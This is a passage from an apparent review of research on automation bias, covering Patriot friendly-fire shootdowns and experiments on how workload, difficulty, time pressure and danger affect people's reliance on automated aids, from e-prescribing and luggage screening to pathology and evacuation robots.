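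The published findings also omit what operators looked at in the last seconds before launch, so readers cannot tell whether the operators' attention had narrowed. The Defense Science Board warned that the data were often too limited to establish the exact causes. Investigators studied the launches that killed friendly aircrew, but if crews accepted the system's label just as quickly in the nine successful engagements, the same habit produced both the successes and the shootdowns.

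Cases in which someone stopped a mistaken launch are even harder to count, because they leave no wreckage and may never reach a board of inquiry. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who remembered a technician from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, bursting through the door and shouting "Don't shoot!"

### What changed afterwards

The standby rule failed within ten days of the Tornado's loss, when a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Every launch needed specific Air Force approval, a process Hawley considers too slow to stop many ballistic missiles. No more missiles came during the war, so the arrangement was not tested then. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

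The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification system, improving the links between units and giving operators more control. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry asked for an identification check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The US Army added oversight to its firing decisions. It also began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them how to question the system's classifications.

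According to later assessments, these changes were insufficient. When the Army tested new Patriot software and a new command post a few years after the war, Hawley observed that friendly shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the upgraded system required more of its operators than the training standard prepared them for. A decade later, Hawley wrote that training was not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before mastering this one. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

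Air-defence crews elsewhere have continued to shoot down friendly aircraft. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that Kuwaiti air defences downed three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, and that the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Navy investigators found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the final minutes of confusion on the Gettysburg.

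## Experiments with several tasks at once: monitoring and prescribing

The Patriot crews faced danger, a deadline and poor information at once, so their decisions cannot show the effect of workload alone. Laboratory experiments isolate workload better because nobody is in danger and the researchers decide how much each person has to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand on a PC flight simulator while watching the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. An automated routine also checked for malfunctions, and people had to catch the ones it missed, so their typical mistake was an omission error.

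The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected. In one condition it stayed either high or low throughout four 30-minute sessions, and in the other it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people who also had other tasks were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it changed. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently and the routine's reliability made no difference.

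### Is it a mistake to look rarely?

The missed failures do not show that people should have looked at the automated system more often, although Parasuraman and colleagues implied this by calling the effect complacency. Each look takes attention from steering and fuel, and a sensible person will look less often at a source that is usually right.

A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose a person looks every T minutes and each look costs the other tasks an amount c. The routine misses λ malfunctions per minute, and each does d units of harm per minute until the person notices it, which takes T ÷ 2 minutes on average. The total cost per minute is

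c ÷ T + λdT ÷ 2

and it is lowest when

T = √(2c ÷ λd)

With c = 1 and d = 2, the best interval is 5 minutes if the routine misses one malfunction every 25 minutes, and 10 minutes if it misses one every 100 minutes. If the experimenter counts a malfunction as caught only when the person responds within one minute, the person who looks every 5 minutes will catch 20% of them and the person who looks every 10 minutes will catch 10%, although both are following the best possible schedule.

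The model is also consistent with the difference between doing many tasks and doing one. With more tasks, a person gives up more with each look, so the best interval between looks is longer. Someone with no other task gives up almost nothing by looking and so has no reason to look away.

Economizing on attention explains the constant condition less well. Some people in that condition had a routine that was always poor, and someone economizing on attention would have had good reason to keep watching it. Their failures look more like a lapse, perhaps because people stop noticing a machine that always behaves the same way.

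*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tests whether people become complacent, using a more detailed model of a similar flight simulation. Unlike the formula above, the model implies that the best way to divide looks between tasks does not depend on how reliable the automation is. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently, which supports the criticism of their behaviour. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less so.

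Any such verdict depends on d, the harm assigned to a missed failure. Missing a failure in a PC simulation hurts no one, so participants may reasonably have set d low. A pilot who checked an engine warning system as rarely would be making a mistake, even if the pilot reasoned the same way.

### Three things that people call workload

Experiments on workload and reliance vary at least three different things:

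- **The number of concurrent tasks.** A driver follows the navigation app while settling a quarrel on the back seat.
- **The difficulty of the judgement.** The junction has five exits and the driver would struggle to choose one even without an app.
- **The effort of verifying the advice.** The driver could confirm the turn, but only by pulling over and unfolding a map.

The flight simulation varied the number of tasks. Stress and time pressure can change even when a person has only one task, and they may not have the same effect on checking.

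### Prescribing with an unreliable alert

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list contained one drug plainly dangerous for that patient. In a third of the cases, the prescribing software correctly warned about it. In another third, the software gave no warning about the dangerous drug and a false alarm about a safe one. In the rest, the warnings were switched off, and the students knew this. Students could always open a drug reference with one click, and were instructed to double-check every alert against it.

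The researchers also varied the load. Simple cases had three drugs to prescribe and six pieces of information, while complex cases had eight drugs and 17 pieces. In some of the simple cases, the software interrupted students while they were reading the drug reference and made them find and remember three figures to calculate a dose. The table shows the percentage of students who made each error.

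| Case | Missed the dangerous drug, no warnings | Missed it, correct warning | Missed it, software silent | Withheld a safe drug after a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 45.8 | 7.5 | 79.2 | 69.2 |
| Simple, with interruption | 54.8 | 8.2 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Complex | 48.3 | 9.2 | 75.0 | 64.2 |

The software's mistakes had a very large effect. Without warnings, only 3% to 13% of students withheld the safe drug. But the extra load had almost no effect on automation bias, and most of the small differences were decreases, contrary to the theory that load increases it.

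Lyell and colleagues suspect that their complex cases were not much harder than their simple ones, since students without warnings missed nearly half the dangerous drugs in both. That is probably part of the explanation, although students did rate the complex cases as more demanding. The interruption was also mild, because half-finished orders stayed on the screen and students had plenty of time to resume them. It replaced the main task for a moment, whereas people in the flight simulation had to steer, manage fuel and monitor all at once. Nearly 80% of students were already missing the error, so there was also limited room for load to raise that figure.

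The software logged which drug references students opened and for how long. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analyses these logs, excluding the interrupted cases. In cases where students opened any reference, they spent 34% of their time reading references when the warnings were off, 18% when the software warned correctly and 27% when it was wrong. They were also less likely to open the entry for the dangerous drug when the software gave no warning about it than when they knew the warnings were off. This is direct evidence of automation bias, because the students replaced some of their own checking with the software's.

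Load changed how students checked the references, but it did not change their errors. Students spent 33.6% of their time on references in simple cases and 19.5% in complex ones. The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for a simple case and 5 minutes 25 seconds for a complex one, so they read references for roughly 55 seconds in a simple case and 63 seconds in a complex one. Simple cases had three drugs and complex ones had eight, so they spent about 18 seconds per drug in simple cases and 8 in complex ones. Students seem to have spent a more or less fixed amount of time checking, however much there was to check. In complex cases they were no less likely to open the one entry that mattered, which may be why their errors did not increase.

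Of the students who opened the reference entry that contradicted a false alarm, 46% still withheld the safe drug. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, students who missed the dangerous drug experienced less mental load than those who caught it. Checking takes effort, so people may feel busy because they are checking.

### Harder judgements

Difficulty affects reliance more consistently when people have nothing to check the advice against. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked online participants to estimate the number of people in photographs of crowds. After making a first estimate, participants saw advice and could revise their answer. The advice differed only in its label, which attributed it either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 other people.

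In the first of three experiments, the weight of advice was 0.15 higher for hard photographs than for easy ones. Someone who first guessed that a photograph showed 200 people, and then saw advice of 300, would move their estimate about 15 people closer to the advice if the photograph was hard than if it was easy. In all three experiments, difficulty increased the weight of advice from algorithms by about 0.04 more than it did for advice from crowds. The experiments had about 1,500 participants in total, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

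These experiments don't show automation bias. In the first two, the advice was always the true answer, and people's own guesses were worse on hard photographs, so they were right to give the advice more weight. In the third, half the advice was twice the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight, and the drop was slightly larger when it came from the algorithm than when it came from the crowd. The result may also depend on the task. Bogert and colleagues cite one earlier study in which difficulty didn't affect people's preference for algorithms and another in which people relied on algorithms less as the task became harder.

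How difficult people believe a task is may affect their reliance on automation as much as how difficult it actually is. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, describe a visual search experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which people used an automated aid more when the researchers labelled the task as difficult, whether or not it was. But when a task labelled difficult also carried a higher reward, people tended to rely more on themselves. If this holds outside the laboratory, the difficulty of a case could make a person rely more on automated advice, while its high stakes could make them rely on it less.

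In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses, with suggestions from a cartoon figure that was right either 82% or 50% of the time. The suggestions generally did not change the students' efficiency, though they helped somewhat on the difficult shapes. Before the analysis, the researchers removed four of the 36 students because they were wrong more than half the time when the more reliable figure gave bad advice on difficult shapes. The researchers took this as a sign that the four were not engaging with the task, but extreme over-reliance would produce the same errors. The remaining data therefore probably understate how far difficulty can lead people to follow bad automated advice.

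People doing a demanding task can fail to take full advantage of good advice. In an online experiment reported in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 128 people moved a ship around a screen to find out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing it. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, so participants had to remember how all six had responded over several turns. In earlier experiments, people working alone were right about half the time. An aid that highlighted the likeliest suspect was much more accurate. Participants often followed it and became faster and more accurate, but they still performed less well than they could have. Telling them why the aid had picked a ship made little difference. The task was demanding for everyone, so the experiment cannot show whether a lighter load would have changed their reliance on the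 aid.

### The effort of checking

Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the literature in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found automation bias even in experiments with a single task, typically a diagnosis in which the advice was complicated to verify. They concluded that automation bias depends on the mental load of the decision and is not limited to people doing several tasks at once.

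Lyell and colleagues describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which people monitored either gauges with the danger zone marked or a display of bare numbers. They monitored less well with the numbers, which required them to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading. The information was available in both cases, but people had less checking to do with the marked gauges.

This evidence doesn't separate the difficulty of verifying the advice from the difficulty of the judgement itself. Bare numbers increase both, as does a prescription list with eight drugs instead of three. A cleaner experiment would keep the reading identical and change only how many clicks it takes to see it.

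The best evidence of increased harmful reliance therefore comes from people doing several tasks at once. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people missed automation failures when they had several tasks but caught them when they had one, and the later review by Parasuraman and Manzey also found that this depended on competing tasks. The Army aviators described earlier accepted help more readily when their workload was high, but that does not show that they missed its errors. People give advice more weight when judgements are difficult, often with good reason. The effort of checking advice is a plausible cause of automation bias, but researchers have not yet isolated its effect.

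### Tired people who checked more

All of these explanations suggest that a person with less attention to spare will check less. Sleep loss is a way to test this, because it reduces a person's capacity without adding tasks. Thirty-two engineering students in Berlin supervised a simulated life-support system, once during the day and once between 4 and 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. An aid diagnosed faults, and the students could check each diagnosis by clicking to reveal the relevant readings. They also had two smaller jobs, recording carbon dioxide levels and confirming a communications link.

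The students found the work more demanding at night, but they checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. They opened 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day, and spent 22.7 seconds checking instead of 19.6. Near the end of the second session, the aid gave its only wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students working by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 working at night. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time.

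The students who followed the wrong diagnosis by day had opened an average of only 61.5% of the necessary readings, while those who caught it had opened all of them. At night, the tired students checked more carefully but were slower to confirm the communications link. They apparently knew they were impaired and put the main job ahead of a minor one. The researchers suggest that the extra checking may also have been a way of fighting sleepiness. In that case, it might occur only when the overall workload is fairly low and tired people have to work at staying alert.

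## Experiments with time limits: target detection, baggage screening and pathology

The tired students in Berlin kept up the quality of their checks by taking longer over them. People with a time limit of only a few seconds per case can't do that, so they have to check less, check faster or leave the decision to the aid.

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues asked people to look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of a diagnostic aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more than those who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. Greater dependence improved the joint performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable, and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. In an earlier paper, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), Rice and Keller had also linked deadlines to greater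 dependence.

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes a related experiment in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. People under time pressure tended to follow it, and did as well as the aid or better. Tunstall and Rice then varied the difficulty of the search, and time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find.

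A simple formula reproduces this pattern. Suppose a person leaves a share r of decisions to an aid with accuracy a, and makes the rest alone with accuracy h:

joint accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × h

In the table, time pressure raises r from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowers h. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Aid's accuracy | Own accuracy, relaxed | Own accuracy, hurried | Joint accuracy, relaxed | Joint accuracy, hurried |
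| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable aid, hard targets | 95% | 80% | 65% | 84.5% | 92% |
| Unreliable aid, hard targets | 65% | 80% | 65% | 75.5% | 65% |
| Reliable aid, easy targets | 95% | 95% | 90% | 95% | 94.5% |

Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could stop people from underusing highly reliable systems. This seems roundabout, because it works only if whoever sets the deadline already knows that the aid is better than the person, and in that case the aid could make the decision alone.

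### Asking for help with 90 seconds left

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment with an aid that people had to ask for help, whereas the aid in the drone task offered advice unasked. At MIT, 16 participants, mostly students, had five minutes to match Tomahawk missiles to missions. They could do this by hand or ask the computer for a plan, which would break no firm rules but would usually not be the best available. In one of two scenarios, new orders after three and a half minutes reversed the priorities of the missions, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

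The odds of calling on the computer more often were twice as high in that scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Doubling the odds would take someone from a 50% chance of asking for help to a 67% chance. Participants' overall scores and the sequences of steps they used did not change significantly. The new orders also added work, so the experiment cannot separate time pressure from workload. Nor does asking for plans more often show that participants accepted them unchecked. The best performer in the hurried scenario improved the computer's plan after asking for it, by changing the assignment of one pair of missiles.

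Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the computer once the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Others had refused to use it from the start because they did not know the algorithm and expected to do better by hand. Time pressure can therefore lead people to neglect advice they have to ask for, even though it makes them follow other advice more.

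### Advice before or after one's own judgement

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, ran two experiments in which people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each luggage X-ray. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. In the first experiment, people with an aid saw its advice before they inspected the bag, and the shorter limit harmed performance with or without an aid. In the second, they saw the advice after inspecting the bag but before making a final decision, and the shorter limit harmed only the people who worked alone.

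A likely explanation is that people who have already inspected a bag know how sure they are. Suppose 20 bags in 100 still look unclear after nine seconds, and 40 after 4.5 seconds. Someone who sees the advice after inspecting each bag can accept it for the unclear ones, and so will rely on the aid more when the limit is short. Someone who saw the advice beforehand has no separate judgement to compare it with. The shorter limit still cuts their search time, and they get no new information after the search.

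Some evidence suggests that people use their own certainty in this way. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 people in the United States saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They decided whether each pair showed the same person, rated how sure they were, and then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer. When the system was right, they switched to its answer on 30% of the pairs where they had been guessing and 7% of those where they had been certain. This is partly because people who are guessing are wrong more often and so disagree with the system more often. But even when they disagreed with it, they switched roughly 70% of the time if they had been guessing and about a quarter of the time if they had been certain.

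However, being unsure of one's own answer is a poor indication of whether the advice is right. When the system was wrong, people who had been guessing switched to its answer on 33% of the pairs.

Advice may not always have to come after a person's own search. In Rieger and Manzey (2024), *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people searched a simulated medical image for target letters. When they worked alone, time pressure made them worse at telling whether a target was present, but when they had a highly reliable aid, it did not. People with the aid also searched less of the image, so they must have known its advice, or counted on getting it, before they finished searching.

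Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, discuss another effect of order, called anchoring, in which people stay too close to whatever they saw or thought first. In an experiment they describe, Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues instead showed the AI's recommendation after people had made an initial decision, and those with more time were more likely to abandon their own answer for the AI's. Time pressure would then make people rely more on advice that comes before their own decision and less on advice that comes after it.

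The face-matching result seems to contradict this, because people saw the advice after giving their own answer and changed their answers more often under time pressure. The results may differ because the faces disappeared after a few seconds but people could take as long as they liked to answer. The limit weakened their first judgement without rushing them when they reconsidered it.

Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the advice also takes time. Mastrianni and colleagues describe a study by Swaroop and colleagues that used a medication task. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster than those who saw it later, with similar accuracy.

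### What hurried people leave unsearched

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* directly measured how much of each X-ray people checked. The X-ray appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then turned grey. The 45 participants, all novices, used a mouse to move a small window over it while the computer recorded how much they uncovered. They had five or ten seconds, and in half the trials they saw an aid's verdict before the image.

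With the shorter limit, people uncovered a smaller part of the bags that contained no weapon. This would be expected if people stop searching once they find a gun, because they can confidently say "no gun" only after searching the whole bag. A short limit therefore mainly shortens the searches behind a "no gun" answer. If an aid has wrongly cleared a bag, those searches could reveal the mistake.

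The short limit also worsened detection when people had the aid, as in the luggage experiment where the advice came first. But the study is a weak test of how people handle an aid's misses, because the aid missed only one weapon in each block of 60 bags, compared with eight false alarms.

In the letter search, people searched less both when they were short of time and when they had an aid. Rieger and Manzey took this as a sign that people followed the aid without thoroughly checking its recommendations. Yet people with the aid performed worse than the aid alone at both levels of time pressure, so they cannot have accepted everything it recommended.

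### Why person and aid together do worse than the aid alone

A person can improve on an aid only by rejecting its wrong advice, and makes things worse by rejecting its right advice. Let a be the aid's accuracy on a two-way choice, k the share of wrong advice that the person rejects, and m the share of right advice that the person rejects. Then:

joint accuracy = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)k

The person adds something only if

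m < k(1 − a) ÷ a

The more accurate an aid is, the harder it is for people to improve on it by overriding it. The facial recognition system was right on 92.3% of pairs, so someone who caught half of its errors would still do worse than the system alone if they rejected more than about 4% of its right answers. Participants averaged 78.9% with its help, so they must have rejected between 15% and 23% of its right answers, depending on how many errors they caught. The researchers had told them how accurate the system was, and without its help they were right on only 65.3% of pairs.

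The same problem appeared in the ship-steering experiment described earlier, where people turned down good advice. It explains how a deadline could improve results, as in Rice's drone task, by discouraging people from overruling an aid that is more accurate than they are. But neither of Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments found this benefit, and in those experiments too, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

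In the face-matching experiment, people changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs when they had seen the faces for two seconds, and on 14.8% when they had seen them for ten. Their first answers were also less accurate after two seconds, so they disagreed with the system more often. If their errors were unrelated to the system's, the reported averages imply that they disagreed on about 39% of pairs after two seconds and 35% after ten. They changed their answer in about 45% of these disagreements after two seconds and 42% after ten. More than half of the rise in reliance therefore came from more frequent disagreement, and the rest came from people giving way more readily.

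Time pressure did not significantly increase how many of the system's wrong answers people accepted. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy by 44% of its starting level with a two-second limit and by 31% with a ten-second limit. That difference is in the expected direction, but each person saw only two system errors at each time limit. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, found no statistically significant effects.

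### Showing people more of the reasoning

If hurried people cannot tell good advice from bad, designers could show them more of the information and reasoning behind it, which researchers call transparency. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024), people assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice, with either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. They used the advice less accurately with the shorter limit and found the work more demanding. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment also caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had less time.

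Transparency improved accuracy overall but did not reduce the harm done by the shorter time limit. For example, transparency might raise accuracy from 70% to 80% when people have 25 seconds, and from 60% to 70% when they have 12. The shorter limit would then lower accuracy by 10 points with or without transparency. Designers thus have reason to offer transparency even when time is short, but it does not make a short limit safe.

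One reason it might not help more is that people need time to use the extra information. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023) studied people looking for conflicts between aircraft. When people gave the correct answer despite wrong advice, they took longer than they did on comparable cases with no aid. A deadline could cut off these slower, correct answers.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* warns that transparency can also make people more inclined to agree with advice, and Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) repeat the warning. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) may rise while the criterion (c) falls, and the lower criterion could be dangerous if the advice is wrong.

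### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Most of these participants were novices who had no professional judgement to defend. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. Rosbach and colleagues published an extended analysis of the same experiment in March 2026.

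The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Pathologists do this routinely, because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work. One common method, direct DNA sequencing, requires at least 25% tumour cells. If a sample has fewer and the pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

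Each expert assessed 20 images alone and the same 20 again two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The estimates, including the errors, came from a working model. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because most of them came from datasets it had not been trained on.

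| Measure | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 is none, 1 is full) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in the overturned cases, in percentage points | 19.42 | 27.79 |

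The AI made estimates more accurate on average. Reliance on it rose significantly under the countdown, but the experts did not abandon correct judgements more often. A judgement counted as correct if it fell on the same side of the 25% threshold as the true value. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but seemed to make it more severe.

The two findings are compatible because frequency depends on whether the final estimate crosses a threshold, while severity depends on how far that estimate is from the true percentage. Suppose the true percentage is 20, an expert's first estimate is also 20 and the AI's estimate is 40. With a weight of advice of 0.48, the final estimate is 20 + 0.48 × 20 = 29.6. With a weight of 0.54, it is 30.8. Both are above the threshold of 25, so each counts as an overturned judgement, but the error grows from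 9.6 points to 10.8.

More generally, the expert crosses the threshold when the weight of advice exceeds

(threshold − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

which here is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. A rise from 0.48 to 0.54 changes the outcome only if this value lies between the two. For an expert who starts at 20, that would require an AI estimate between about 29.3 and 30.4. Few images are likely to fall in so narrow a range, so a modest rise in reliance could easily leave the count unchanged.

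### How far the pathology figures can be trusted

The same arithmetic casts doubt on higher reliance as the explanation for the greater severity. Higher reliance adds 1.2 points of error in the example, but the gap in the experiment was 8.4 points. For a rise of 0.06 in the weight to produce that gap, the AI's estimate would have to be about 140 points away from the expert's, on a 100-point scale. In the 2024 version, reliance within the overturned cases was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it, which would still require a distance of about 120 points. Unless the hurried experts moved furthest in exactly the cases where the AI was most wrong, something other than reliance must have caused most of the gap.

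The gap may have been due to chance, because each average is based on 19 cases and errors varied widely within each group. If the cases are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 21 points.

The finding of equal counts is just as uncertain. With 19 cases out of 280 in each condition, the true difference could plausibly be as much as four percentage points in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a rise from 7% to 11%. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few cases to detect such effects reliably.

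Another problem is that the 7% rate divides the overturned judgements by all 560 estimates made with the AI. Wrong advice can overturn a judgement only if the expert was initially right and the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side for four of the 20 images and the experts were initially right about those images 75% of the time. There would then have been 84 chances for such an error, and 38 errors would be a rate of 45%. Equal counts could also hide a difference between the conditions. If the countdown left, say, 40 correct judgements to overturn instead of 50, 19 errors in each condition would be 48% of the chances under time pressure and 38% without it.

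Even the rise in reliance is somewhat uncertain. Rosbach and colleagues measured it with the alternative formula described earlier, which counts movement in any direction as reliance. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will give somewhat different answers even without advice. If hurried estimates vary more, the formula will show more reliance under the countdown even if the AI had no more influence. A statistical model that accounts for direction also gave the AI's estimate more weight with time pressure (0.48) than without it (0.41). This supports the finding, but noisier first estimates could affect that comparison too. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the movement was noise.

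Giving the AI's advice more weight might also have been sensible, because the experts' unaided estimates were worse under the countdown. On the clinical question, however, the advice caused more errors than it corrected. Experts moved their estimates across the 25% threshold to follow it 67 times, which corrected 29 wrong judgements and made 38 right ones wrong. An aid can reduce the average error and still cause more wrong decisions if its mistakes fall near the point where the decision changes.

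As Rosbach and colleagues point out, pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown on each one. A pathologist with 100 seconds for ten images could spend five seconds on each of eight easy ones and 30 on each of two hard ones. A ten-second countdown on each image prevents this, so it may exaggerate the harm of being busy. But it also ensures that each image gets ten seconds, while a pathologist facing a real backlog might not look at some images properly.

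### Trauma doctors and drone operators

Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians a limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Each clinician assessed 12 cases, some without AI, some with an AI summary of the patient's information, and some with an AI summary and a recommendation.

The clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than without AI, although some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone was not significantly better than no AI, but it was also not significantly worse than the summary and recommendation together. The AI did not slow the clinicians down. Because the recommendation came at the end of each case, many had already made an initial decision and used the recommendation to check it. This fits the finding that advice works better in luggage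 screening when it comes second. Every case had a time limit, so the experiment does not show how the limit affected reliance.

Waiting to give a recommendation is also difficult in a real emergency. Information about the patient keeps arriving, so a later recommendation can draw on more of it but leaves less time to act.

Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, who played drone operators choosing whether to attack. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation shown after they read the scenario. They attacked in 96% of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% where it was clearly wrong, and 60% where they had to weigh a military advantage against harm to civilians or infrastructure. The type of scenario was the only factor reported to affect these rates.

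The researchers had expected time pressure to increase reliance on the AI, but the rate of attacks is a poor test of that. If an AI recommends attacking in some scenarios and holding back in others, people could follow it much more closely without attacking more or less often overall. Participants did feel less responsible for their decisions. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average fell from 75 to 69 when they had the AI, and from 73 to 71 when they had less time. Salatino and colleagues see the effect of time pressure as support for the idea that it may lead to overreliance. A difference of about two points in how responsible people felt is weak evidence for that, especially when the experiment did not report how often they accepted wrong advice.

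Longer deliberation does not guarantee better checking either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer over decisions when the researchers raised the stakes. When decisions took longer, people were generally better at keeping a correct answer despite wrong advice, but they also rejected more good advice. With higher stakes, however, people tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong, though this difference was not statistically significant. People also chose how long to take, so the extra time may have reflected difficulty or worry rather than careful checking.

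## Experiments on danger: the evacuation robot and the virtual height

A countdown puts people under time pressure but not in danger. Two experiments that simulated danger had results that seem to contradict each other. During a staged fire, every participant followed a guide robot, including people who had just watched it navigate badly. At a virtual height of 70 metres, people checked a machine's diagnosis more thoroughly than they did near the ground.

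### The guide robot

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) describes a staged-fire experiment with 26 participants at Georgia Tech. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled a robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side as it led each participant to a conference room. Half the participants saw the robot guide them badly, for example by entering the wrong room and circling twice.

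The participants then shut the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot rather than leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which was in another direction and had exit signs.

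The researchers tested worse robots on another 16 people. In one variant, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down, but people still followed it during the fire. In another, it pointed six people to a dark room with furniture partly blocking the door. According to Gizmodo, two of them squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the exit.

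*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) combines the results from all the variants. Of the 29 people whose robot had made a mistake, 27 "followed or stood by" it, as did all 13 whose robot had not made one. These figures count the two people who stood still outside the dark room as compliant, although they did not go where the robot pointed.

Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, but only 13 of them had seen it navigate badly. With a group that small, the true rate of following among such people could plausibly be as low as 75%, so the experiment may have missed a real effect of the robot's mistakes.

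Although the robot had a poor record, following it in the main experiment was not clearly an error. It pointed to a real exit, and the hallway that participants had come through was full of smoke. As Gizmodo notes, they could have assumed that the robot knew where the fire was. The dark room is a better test of whether people accept bad advice, and only two of the six participants followed it fully.

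When the researchers asked participants whether they trusted the robot, 81% said that following it meant they did. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this afterwards from their own behavior. Many had looked almost entirely at the robot and had not noticed the exit sign, as attentional narrowing would predict. If they saw only one way out, following the robot may not have been a choice to trust it.

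Other participants said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations from the researchers, including politeness and a belief that following the robot was part of completing the experiment. If many participants felt safe, the results provide little evidence about fear.

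The high rate at which people follow the robot seems to be repeatable. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a smoke alarm surprised 112 people, some alone and some in groups, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports a preregistered replication, in virtual reality, of an earlier physical evacuation. People's choice of exit, evacuation times and trust in the robot were all close to those in the physical building.

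### Did the alarm make people follow?

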